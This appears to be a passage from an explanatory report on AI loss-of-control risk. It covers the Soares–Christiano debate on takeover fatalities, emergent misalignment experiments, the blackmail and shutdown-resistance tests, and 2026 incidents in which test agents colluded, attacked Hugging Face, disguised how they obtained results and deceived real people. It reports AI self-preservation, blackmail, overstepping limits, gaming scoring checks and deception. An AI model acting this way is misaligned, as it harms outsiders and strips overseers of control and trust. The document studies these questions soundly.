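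Training can also go wrong when the reward is right. Suppose developers penalise the agent whenever it takes the hospital's power, and every hospital in training has a meter they can read. The agent could learn to avoid harming patients, or it could learn to avoid readings that displease its developers. Both goals lead to the same action in every training case, so both earn the same reward. If the agent later works near a hospital without a meter, it will leave the supply alone if it learned the first goal and take the power if it learned the second. In the second case, the agent never cared about the patients, though an observer might think it had stopped caring.

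Better rewards fix a badly specified objective. When a goal generalises wrongly, developers need to train and test the machine in more varied situations, including hospitals without meters, but they have to think of those situations in advance.

Concern is especially easy to imitate in conversation. In *Niceness is unnatural*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, observes that people benefit from really caring about others when others can verify it, because people are good at spotting pretenders. A developer who grades a model on its written answers has more trouble telling the difference, because a caring model and a good imitation produce the same text and get the same grade.

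### Would a tiny amount of concern save us?

A superintelligence might care about humans very slightly rather than not at all. In a well-known exchange, Soares and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, discussed whether that would be enough.

Soares (2023) argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a truly indifferent AI wouldn't just leave people alone. He quotes his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". Living things also store energy. Soares recalls, from a calculation he had not checked for years, that burning a square metre of the biosphere gives about ten times the energy that a square metre of sunlight provides in a day. The Sun has far more energy than the biosphere, but the AI would use both if each yielded more energy than it takes to collect. If it enclosed the Sun to capture all its light, the Earth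 would freeze anyway.

Soares argues that people haven't killed all the cows because we don't yet know how to turn a cow's parts into something more useful than a cow. The number of horses fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and the remaining horses survive because some people like having them around. An AI that liked having us around would spare us too, but he thinks that making an AI care about us even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving alignment. He also argues that an AI could have a reason to kill us that is unrelated to indifference, because people who have built one superintelligence might build a rival to it.

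Christiano replied in the comments on the post that Soares should say how much the AI would gain by not sparing people. His own guess was between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. He thought sparing people would mainly delay the AI, because industry that grew as fast as possible would ruin the climate they need. He guessed the delay would be closer to a month than a year, which is very little for a machine with the rest of the universe to expand into.

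Suppose that sparing people would take a billionth of an AI's resources, and that the AI would give up a millionth to keep them alive. It would then be willing to give up a thousand times what is needed. Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people spend much more than this on protecting the environment or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He thinks preferences form in a messy way, so it is hard to be confident that an AI's concern for the civilisation that built it would be exactly zero. He acknowledges that when sparing people takes so little, a slight wish to be rid of them would also decide the outcome.

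Sparing people could sometimes require a much larger sacrifice, however. If two AI systems are fighting, a month's delay to spare people could lose one of them half of everything it could have had, instead of a billionth. An AI willing to give up only a millionth for people would then not spare them. Christiano considered this sort of conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die out after an AI takeover. A weak AI might also kill people because it has no other way to be sure of winning, and some AIs might want something incompatible with our survival, such as turning the Earth itself into a giant data centre. He thought all three were more likely than an AI killing people out of pure indifference, and he put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50%.

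Soares answered that his post was only about an AI that is utterly indifferent. He doesn't expect long fights over resources because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead. He accepted that an AI might well care a little about something like humans, but he expects it would then build an improved version of whatever it cared about. He compares this to people who decide to preserve nature and then redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffer. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, published by If Anyone Builds It to accompany a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, adds that acting nicely 95% of the time doesn't make an AI 95% nice.

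Christiano's argument about resources seems right. His figures are guesses, but the AI in the example would spare humans even if doing so took a hundred times more resources. Soares is also right that the argument only works if the AI cares about people as they are, or about what they want, and not just about something that resembles them. Nobody knows which kind of concern training would be more likely to produce.

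Most later writers take a position between the two. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* guesses that about half of all people would die in a takeover, on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that slightly wrong values matter most in a machine that cares about long-term outcomes and optimises very hard for them, and that developers don't need to build such machines. Even if an AI took over and spared everyone, people would have permanently lost control.

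### Can training remove concern?

A machine that starts out with some concern for people could lose it when its developers train it further. The best-known evidence is a 2025 experiment in which Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on a small set of 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each paired with an answer containing code with security flaws. The model then began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, recommended violence as a quick way to make money, and argued for eradicating humanity.

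The effect is called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it by accident, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). It differs from a jailbreak, where a user tricks a model into dropping its restrictions. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that the fine-tuned model can still refuse directly harmful requests while its answers to open-ended questions get worse.

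The size of the effect depends on the model and the test. When *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o, deception rose by 23.1 percentage points and misalignment on a general alignment test rose by 13.4. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) used Qwen2.5-32B, an openly available model, and found that 2.1% of answers were misaligned in the usual chat format and 4.8% in a plainer one. After the same training on secure code, the rate was about zero, so fine-tuning on code does not by itself cause the problem.

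Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car repair and several other subjects, and every set of bad advice made it more misaligned than insecure code had. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. In another experiment, they used reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own answers and a grader scores each one. Rewarding bad answers also caused misalignment. Scores carry much less information than written examples, which suggests to Wang and colleagues that the model already had a representation of misaligned behaviour that training could draw on.

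They looked for this representation with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into components, many of which correspond to a recognisable theme. They narrowed 2.1 million components down to ten that most strongly controlled the misalignment. The most effective of these corresponded to a "toxic persona". Adding it to ordinary GPT-4o's activity made that model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed the bad behaviour. On this account, the model has learned from its training text to write as many kinds of character, and rewarding bad answers makes it write more like a nasty one. A model trained to reason in words before answering sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in its reasoning.

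Others attribute the effect to the intentions implied by the training data, or to the training process itself. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, note that researchers have supported each account with different models, data and code, so nobody has been able to test the accounts against one another. The model's state before the narrow fine-tuning also matters. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used a model's internal activity before that fine-tuning to partly predict how misaligned its answers would be afterwards. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that models that were better aligned at the start worsened more (a correlation of −0.60), though they also had more room to get worse.

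To make results easier to compare, Domingues and colleagues put eight models through 13 kinds of fine-tuning and tested them for eight behaviours, including deception, flattery and anti-human sentiment. Models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment could behave very differently. The overall rate therefore may not show whether a model has lost concern for humans, because a model that flatters people more may have the same score as one that argues for getting rid of them.

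So narrow training can change how a model treats people in general without anyone intending it. But the result looks more like hostility than indifference. An indifferent model would have no reason to suggest that anyone electrocute themselves, and the answers seem to imitate a villain. The training data were also unusually bad. When Wang and colleagues used data written by people, they saw broad misalignment only in models that had become slightly incoherent or were slightly misaligned to begin with.

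Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment, which is good news for a developer who notices the problem. It also suggests that whatever makes these models considerate is easy to change, since 6,000 programming answers could disrupt it and 200 examples could restore it.

### Measuring how much models value people

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure the weight that ordinary models give to people. They described 500 possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models to choose between them in pairs, answering only A or B. They asked each question with the options in both orders and fitted a utility, or score, to every outcome. In their model, each utility varies a little from one occasion to the next, with an average μ and a spread σ, and

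probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ turns the gap between the two averages into a probability. When the averages are equal, the probability is 50%. When they differ by as much as the combined spread, it is about 84%.

To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number N of people in each outcome and fitted the curve U(N) = a ln N + b. If a is 1 for both Americans and Japanese, and b is 0 for Americans and 2.3 for Japanese, then ten American lives have the same utility as one Japanese life, because ln 10 is about 2.3. They report roughly this exchange rate for GPT-4o. They also report that the model valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of certain people.

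One objection is that the answers depend on the wording of the question. A model with no preference between Japanese and American lives must still choose A or B. Reversing the options corrects for a habit of picking whichever comes first, but not for the effect of the wording. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o may deny valuing one country's people over another's if asked directly. They take the pattern of choices to reveal its real values, but one could equally conclude that it has no settled values here and that different kinds of questions produce different answers.

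There is evidence of consistency in the largest models. Less than 1% of their sampled triples of preferences were circular, with x preferred to y, y to z, and z to x. When these models answered open-ended questions, they named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is well above chance if there are many options, but the open-ended answers still often differed from the fitted preferences. A better test would present a model with the same trade-off in many wordings, and also as a decision within a task.

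Even taken at face value, the results don't show indifference. A model that values its own wellbeing above a stranger's may still value the stranger's wellbeing, and GPT-4o's utility rose with the number of lives. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models tended to be strongly averse to gaining power by force, although a few were not. Less reassuringly, larger models were also more opposed to having their values changed.

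### Hinton's maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, thinks developers should try to build concern for humans into AI. He told a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that AI models should have "maternal instincts", as Rogelberg (2025) reported in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, he thinks trying to keep machines permanently subservient won't work, and that people should relate to a superintelligence as a child does to its mother. A mother and her baby are the only example he knows of a more intelligent being that lets a less intelligent one control it. He repeated the proposal that December in an interview for Zhao's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (2025).

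He also doubts that the concern would fade. In a passage Palmer quotes in *Enriching generative AI with proprietary data*, he says most of these AI mothers wouldn't want to get rid of the instinct, "because they don't want us to die". This is the argument that agents protect their goals, applied in our favour. But it is little help when someone else does the training, as when researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code. A machine that protects its concern for us would also resist correction if the concern turned out to be slightly wrong.

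Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who spoke at the same conference, objected that humans must remain in control from the beginning, according to Boston Global Forum's *Why AI Needs a Radical Rethink* (2025). Hinton would presumably prefer this too, if it can be done. Li's approach requires a way for people to control something much more intelligent than they are, and Hinton's requires a way to make it care about them. Human mothers got their instincts from evolution, and a developer who rewards motherly behaviour in an AI may get only an imitation of those instincts.

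Even if it works, a machine that cares for humans as a mother cares for her child could still overrule them. Good mothers often overrule their children, and the self-driving car should ignore a toddler who reaches for the off switch. A baby can get its mother out of bed at night, but it has no say in larger decisions, such as where the family lives.

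## Do today's AI systems show either kind of behaviour?

Researchers have tested how existing AI models treat people who get in their way, mostly by inventing situations in which a model can protect itself or its task only by acting against someone's interests. Since the summer of 2026, they have also had records of AI agents that targeted real organisations during tests.

### The blackmail test

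The best-known staged test is *Agentic Misalignment*, which Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic published in June 2025. They gave 16 models from several developers the job of handling email at a fictional company. In the main scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair.

The threat of replacement might push a model towards blackmail here, and so might a conflict between the goal in its instructions and the company's new plans. When both were present, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of trials, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. When neither was present, most models never made the threat, and the highest rate for any model was 3%.

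The threat of replacement was enough to make some models act harmfully, even when the new system would pursue the same goal. In a second scenario, a conflict of goals was enough to make some leak confidential files to a competitor. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) reports that models in a third scenario often left an executive to die in a locked room, though Lynch and colleagues themselves called that situation highly improbable.

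These models read about the same affair in every trial, including those with neither pressure, but with few exceptions they used it only when the executive's plans gave them a reason to. So some models do treat a person as a threat in the literal sense used earlier, at least in a story written to bring this out.

The main dispute is over how much the story contributed. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critique from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that the supplementary material for the blackmail test openly describes how the scenario ruled out other ways for the model to reach its goal and put it under strong pressure. The 96% rate is therefore very weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail anyone at a real company, and Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such case.

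Claude Opus 4 also blackmailed the executive far more often in trials where it wrote that the situation was real (55.1%) than in trials where it wrote that the situation was a test (6.5%). If models behave better when they suspect a test, a low blackmail rate in a later test is weaker evidence that they would behave well in real use.

This makes the 2026 replication hard to interpret. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reused the blackmail and espionage scenarios to try out a way of prompting models to reason about ethical dilemmas. Measuring any improvement required models that misbehaved under ordinary prompting, but the experiment found none. Models from every vendor clearly refused the espionage. In the blackmail scenario they refused or hedged, and some answers hit the length limit partway through what looked like a refusal. The paper concludes that a real test will need harder and less public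 scenarios. Developers may have made their models better behaved, or the models may have been trained on descriptions of this famous test, and either would produce the same result.

### The shutdown test

Palisade Research, an American non-profit, ran a simpler test in 2025. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, calls it the most comprehensive assessment of shutdown resistance so far. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of trials.

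In those trials, the instructions didn't tell the models to allow the shutdown. When Schlatter and colleagues added a request to comply, the rate of resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When they told Grok 4 to comply even if this interfered with its task, it still resisted 67% of the time. Its rate dropped to 2% only when they wrote that the request took priority over "literally any other instruction".

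Thorstad accepts that some present systems resist shutdown in some situations and that some future ones probably will. But he objects to inferring that future systems would resist even when their actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe. In Palisade's test, resisting shutdown harmed nobody. The test was also a single study of one task, and once the researchers had asked the models to comply, most of the remaining resistance came from one of the 13 models.

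His objection to the inference seems right. An agent that gives people any real weight has much more reason to accept shutdown when lives depend on it than when carrying on would only break an instruction. An agent that gives them no weight has no such extra reason, but we can't distinguish the two with a test where nothing is at stake. It is also a little worrying that the models resisted when they had nothing to gain except a few more answers.

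### What would show a motive to survive?

A model that resists shutdown might have survival as a final goal. There are duller explanations, however.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, suspected that the models didn't know which of their instructions took priority. A model can't both finish a set of problems and accept a shutdown before the end. They built a similar but stricter test, which counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 7% of trials at first. When they warned it in the instructions that a shutdown might come and asked it to comply, it did so in 84%.

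They then told the model that this request took precedence over everything else, and it complied in all 1,000 trials. It did the same when also told that a newer model would replace it. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time, in 500 trials each. Thorstad notes that the clearer instructions specified exactly how to let the shutdown happen, which may explain why they worked better than Palisade's.

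In one version, the shutdown came only after the model finished its task, and all three models complied every time without clarified instructions. This is the strongest evidence against a survival motive, because a model that valued staying in operation for its own sake would have as much reason to resist after the last problem as before it. Palisade's researchers agree that a tendency to complete tasks explains their results better than a drive to survive.

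But the coffee robot would also stop resisting once it had finished its errand. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's results count against survival as a final goal, but they fit survival as an instrumental goal rather well. Unlike the coffee robot, the models readily give way to a clear instruction. This is a real safeguard as long as someone thinks of the right instruction in advance. The engineers who protected the hospital forgot to protect the water pumps. A model would show a motive of self-preservation if it still resisted when its task was finished and its instructions were clear, or if it sacrificed some of its success at the task to stay in operation.

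Role-play is another explanation. *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, an April 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine, describes chatbots as improvisers that continue whatever scene they are in. If a machine in the scene faces replacement, they are likely to continue as the fiction they learned from does. The essay's main example is a story Hinton told an audience in July 2025 about a chatbot that acted to avoid being replaced. He took it to show that the chatbot really didn't want to be shut down. According to transcripts from the testing organisation Apollo Research, the chatbot had been instructed to achieve its goal at all costs and told that "nothing else matters".

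Hinton replied to the magazine with the instrumental convergence argument. Mitchell answered that people don't behave this way, since someone who goes to get you a cup of coffee doesn't start by gathering all the world's resources and making sure nobody can stop them.

People fetching coffee, however, care about many other things and know that coffee isn't worth much. Telling a model that nothing else matters is telling it to ignore all of that. Apollo's test is therefore better evidence of what a single-minded agent would do than of whether models are single-minded by default.

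If role-play explains the resistance, models should resist more when the situation resembles fiction. Researchers could test this by keeping the same incentives but removing the drama, for example by having an accounting agent process a routine invoice that happens to cancel its own licence. If the resistance disappeared, the models were probably imitating stories. If it remained, self-preservation would become more plausible, though the agent might still only be trying to finish its work. Palisade's maths problems are already fairly dull, which is some evidence that drama isn't the whole explanation. Researchers could also train a model on text without any stories about machines that resist shutdown and see whether it still resisted, but this would be more expensive.

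The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo told Quanta Magazine that an AI would need something like a body to care about its survival. It would have to maintain itself, and doing the wrong thing would have to put its existence at risk. What a chatbot writes doesn't put its existence at risk. If Di Paolo is right, no test could find real self-preservation in today's language models, but an operator who couldn't turn one off would face the same problem whether or not the self-preservation was real. Mitchell similarly concedes that a system with access to your bank account could do catastrophic damage "even if they're just role-playing".

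Summerfield and colleagues question the quality of the evidence more than any particular explanation of it. They compare research on AI "scheming" (the covert pursuit of misaligned goals) to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Those researchers lived with their chimps, noted the most impressive signs and read a lot into them. The psychologist Herb Terrace eventually recorded every interaction with his chimp, Nim Chimpsky, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs.

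A widely repeated story about GPT-4 shows the same problem. In the usual version, the model decided to hire a human worker online to get past a test meant to keep out robots, and lied to the worker by claiming to be blind. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher suggested the hiring website and did the browsing, which the model couldn't do. The plan therefore didn't come from the model, though as far as anyone knows it did make up the lie itself.

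They also complain that many studies lack a proper control condition. A model that has to both answer as many questions as possible and shut itself down may waver between the two, which sounds sinister because it involves a shutdown. They suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless subject, such as instructions that tell a model to recommend one dessert while also informing it that another is better.

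Suppose a model ignores the interrupting instruction in 90% of trials when the interruption is its own shutdown. If it also ignores a harmless interruption, such as a request to switch to a different spreadsheet, in 88% of trials, wavering between conflicting instructions explains nearly all of the effect. If it ignores the harmless one in only 30%, the other 60 percentage points need another explanation, and self-preservation becomes a serious candidate. The harmless interruption would have to set back the model's task just as much as the shutdown, since otherwise the gap might only reflect how much work the model stood to lose.

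Summerfield and colleagues don't claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models. Their paper is from July 2025, and a year later their own institute had to investigate behaviour that nobody had scripted.

### The incidents of 2026

The largest incident took place in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reported at the time that the agents were after the answers to the test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, judged instead that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). It also found that agents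 joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task.

METR's judgement about motives is the best available, but it comes from three people who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied on AI agents for much of the reading, though they describe those agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says this left out nothing important to its conclusions except where the text notes it.

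Later that month, AISI found that agents in one of its own tests had acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In some of these, the agents tried to deceive real people without being told to. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* explains that the agents didn't break out of AISI's test environment, since AISI had deliberately given them internet access and turned off the developers' safety filters. AISI found no evidence that these actions caused real-world harm.

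Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes a smaller case, which OpenAI disclosed on 18 November. An agent prepared to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never went through with it. OpenAI wasn't sure of the cause, but thought it might lie in training meant to help models resist malicious instructions.

### Did the agents do as they were asked?

LeCun has "zero concerns" about these incidents. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents "are doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He blamed OpenAI for leaky, badly designed test environments and considers the incidents totally preventable. Others are concerned but describe the agents in similar terms. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, told Fortune that the agents never deviated from their goal and followed it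 in the cleverest way they could find. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", after the genie who grants a wish to the letter.

Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* goes further and interprets the attack as obedience. Between 30% and 40% of the test's tasks were impossible as instructed, but the agents kept working on them. The essay argues that real agency is the ability to form one's own goals, and that the simplest test for it is whether a system can refuse a task because of its own values. These agents pursued the goal they were given, so in the essay's view they are instruments and the people who set the goals remain responsible.

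The essay also reports that a minority of the agents refused to join the attack, calling it unethical and outside their task. They were refusing other agents rather than their human operators, so this doesn't quite pass the essay's test. But it shows that the assignment didn't require agents to join, since some with the same kind of assignment stayed out.

LeCun is right if "asked" refers to the score that the test rewarded, because the agents did pursue it. But they didn't do what OpenAI wanted. Nobody there wanted a break-in at another company, and METR's findings suggest that many of the agents could tell. Agents that do what they were literally asked but nothing like what anyone intended are misaligned, as Wiener's bottle factory was.

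The November email case fits LeCun's description less well. Copying someone's email to an outsider doesn't obviously serve any task a user had set, and OpenAI tentatively explains the behaviour as a side effect of training.

His claim that better engineering would have prevented the incidents is stronger. AISI admits that it left internet access open and had no monitoring built to watch the agents as they worked. It also hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone, because it thought models with alignment training wouldn't need the instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its limits. AISI can correct these mistakes, but it says they don't fully explain the behaviour, because in other runs the agent acted the same way when it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

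Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, agrees with LeCun that the agents had no secret ambitions but still concludes that they are dangerous. He made this argument in October, after The New York Times reported another incident, this time at Anthropic. Marcus (2026), in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*, compares the agents to cars with defective brakes, which a manufacturer has to recall whatever caused the defect.

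Stuart Russell goes further than Marcus and calls the incidents "significant loss of control events". The Hindustan Times quotes him as saying that agents took over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. According to the same newspaper, the United Nations' scientific panel on AI defines loss of control as any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. By that definition Russell has a good case, since OpenAI did not reliably constrain its agents. The narrower sense used here also requires that people have lost the ability to correct or stop the system. AISI ended all its runs within about an hour of the first alert, although the agents' unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, almost a week after the break-in at Hugging Face had ended.

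### Hostility, indifference or lost concern?

None of the incidents suggests that an agent harmed anyone for the sake of it. In the Hugging Face case, the obstacle was a scoring program, and people hardly appeared as opponents. METR found that the agents looked for ways to disguise how they had obtained their results because they wrongly believed the program would check. In the AISI case, one agent came closer to treating people as a threat when it tried to deceive a real person whose approval it needed. It treated that person as an obstacle, much as the models in the blackmail test treated the executive.

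There isn't much sign of self-preservation either. According to Social Europe, some agents ended their own runs to produce information useful to the others. That is hard to reconcile with a drive to survive, but it makes sense if the agents were trying to beat the test as a group.

The evidence fits indifference best, though mostly indifference to limits and not yet to people. An agent that recognises that an action is out of bounds and takes it anyway has given the limit too little weight. In terms of the example of the computing centre that could take a hospital's power, the agent may have given other people's interests some weight, but too little for it to leave them alone. The agents that declined to join the attack evidently gave those interests enough weight.

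In the AISI case, this conclusion depends on what the agents believed. If an agent thought the person at the other end was part of a simulation, its behaviour is weak evidence of how much weight it gives to real people. AISI describes its evidence on this point as mixed. Researchers could test whether the belief matters by running the same task with targets the agent has good reason to think are real, and again with targets it has good reason to think are fictional. In the blackmail test, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed more often when it described the situation as real, so we shouldn't assume that the agents misbehaved because they thought the situation was fictional.

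Lost concern is the hardest of the three claims to test because it requires comparing the same system before and after some change. Experiments on emergent misalignment have made that comparison in the laboratory, but nobody has made it for the agents in these incidents. One reason to try is a report in Social Europe that OpenAI's agents had found similar ways to communicate and cheat during their training, that training reinforced this behaviour, and that the agents rebuilt it from scratch after OpenAI wiped the channels they had used. Training may have weakened a respect for limits that the models once had, or it may have taught them a useful trick without changing anything else about them.

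According to The Decoder, METR says that to explain the behaviour, investigators would need to run the models themselves, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. The most informative step would be an ablation, in which they remove part of the training data and see whether the behaviour goes away. If a model trained without examples of rewarded cheating refused to join an attack on outsiders, and one trained with them agreed, that would be good evidence that the second model had stopped caring about people.

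### How assessors rate the present risk

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, written by independent experts with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair, concludes that current systems lack the capabilities to cause a loss of control but are improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. The report defines loss of control as a situation in which people have no clear way to regain control, a much stricter standard than Russell applied to the summer's incidents. It came out in February, five months before the break-in at Hugging Face.

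In its sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, also from February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk that the model's misaligned actions would contribute to a catastrophe as very low but not negligible. Hubinger's "low" rating of the risk from current models, in September, also came from inside the company. A developer knows its models better than outsiders do, but it also has a commercial interest in a low rating.

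AISI is part of the British government and doesn't sell AI models. It has not quantified the overall risk from the agents it tested. In its incident report, AISI says there is no clear sign of similar activity outside testing, and that it cannot yet say how likely such behaviour would be under other conditions.

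## Why do some argue that recent AI advances have not made the risk more urgent?

Many people accept that AI has improved enormously since 2023 but deny that losing control of it has become a more urgent problem. Their reasons differ widely, so a reply to one reason may not address the others.

### Three routes to the same conclusion

Some think the advances haven't changed the probability of a catastrophe. The computer scientist Cal Newport took this view in September 2026 in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He writes that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or whether one is possible, and that making language models bigger "won't be nearly enough". He thinks AI companies avoid the problem by claiming that their models will program better versions of themselves. Judging by current trends, he expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk".

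One of his readers objected that the best models had gone from under 2% to a perfect score within the year on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test that doesn't use language. ARC Prize, which runs the test, did give OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 99.9%, but in a setup that used features designed by OpenAI. In ARC Prize's standard setup, the model scored 62.7%. The rise is very large in either case, though another reader replied that such tests measure something narrower than intelligence.

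Others accept that the risk may have grown but think different problems should come first. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published the same day as the Statement on AI Risk, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) accepted that the year's leap in capabilities was "perhaps increasing the probability" that a future system would go rogue and wipe out humanity. But they wrote that a global priority must be urgent as well as important, and that other AI risks were as important and "much more urgent".

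Their main argument is a dilemma for the statement's signatories. If the signatories believe that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres at once, and the researchers should demand that these systems be eliminated instead of trying to make them safe. If they don't believe this, they presumably think that runaway AI is some way off and depends on a scientific advance nobody can foresee. In that case, Lazar and colleagues argue, we should first deal with the risks we can already reduce, such as growing inequality and the use of AI by governments and companies to limit freedom. They also ask why anyone would trust us to handle the risks of future AI if we won't do the hard work of addressing present ones.

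This probably described most signatories in 2023, but it no longer fits all of them. Amodei, who signed, now worries about what a swarm of agents could do within 6 to 12 months, and he has asked for a slower pace instead of a shutdown. That isn't obviously inconsistent, because someone who sees a small chance of disaster within five years could reasonably want a lot of preparation without wanting to close every data centre immediately. An advance that nobody can foresee could still come before the safeguards are ready.

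Lazar and colleagues seem to call a risk urgent mainly when the harm is already happening. Such harms are also urgent because another year without action means another year of fraud and biased decisions. But this doesn't show that waiting to address loss of control would do little harm.

A third group thinks the danger is real but can be dealt with later. *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, comes close to this view. It accepts that building a superintelligence would be extremely risky without progress on alignment, and that developers must eventually face the problem. But it argues there is "still plenty of time", partly because there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician.

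That was in July 2025, and the claim has held up poorly, since agents now write much of the code at the companies that develop them. Someone who found the Brookings argument convincing should now think there is less time than there seemed to be then. The argument makes urgency depend on progress, so it can't support the view that progress makes no difference.

The economist Robin Hanson made a more general case for waiting in 2019, before ChatGPT existed. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thought it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk, because people would know more about the problem later and resources spent now can't be spent then. For example, if a foundation invests its $100 million safety research budget at 5% a year, it will have about $163 million in ten years, and researchers may have a much better idea of which projects are worth funding.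 Waiting looks sensible if the later money can buy the same protection, but it is a mistake if part of the work takes ten years no matter how much anyone spends, or if the danger arrives in eight years.

Language models don't seem to have changed Hanson's mind about AI risk. In *AI risk, again*, Hanson (2023) wrote in March that models like ChatGPT had "recently spooked a great many". A month later, in Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he complained that worriers wanted guarantees now "instead of waiting to deal with such problems when we understand them better". He expected progress to be rapid but mostly gradual, with many organisations supplying AIs of similar ability. These organisations would test their systems carefully because they and their customers would suffer the consequences of most alignment mistakes.

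The break-in at Hugging Face does not fit this last point well, because Hugging Face had neither built nor bought the agents. Hanson did allow for mistakes that hurt outsiders more than the organisations responsible. He suggested extending liability law to cover such mistakes, and perhaps requiring insurance.

Marcus wrote in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (September 2026) that machines are not trying to take over the world, "at least not at present nor anytime soon", though superintelligence will presumably exist eventually. He argued that even a superintelligence with a motive would need a way to kill every last person, and said he had never seen a convincing explanation of how it would do that. His view of extinction has apparently changed little since June 2023, when he told the news agency AFP that existential threats might currently be "overblown", according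 to The Star's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* (2023).

Marcus still considers AI dangerous, though. *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026) reports his warning that AI will lead to deaths and that self-regulation is not enough. He therefore thinks AI is an urgent problem but extinction is not. His argument about extinction also has little bearing on loss of control, because people could permanently lose control of AI without dying out.

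In Seoul, LeCun said that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity, a position close to Newport's. He also made a different argument, that AI improves gradually. This is a reason to expect time to prepare, which would matter only if there were a risk.

### Can new evidence support an old argument?

Omohundro and Bostrom had completed their argument before large language models existed. It applies to any capable agent with a goal, and none of its steps depends on how the agent works. A sceptic can therefore say that the success of language models has not made the argument any stronger than it was in 2012. Newport makes a similar complaint about self-improving AI, which he calls a "warmed-over version" of an idea from the 1960s.

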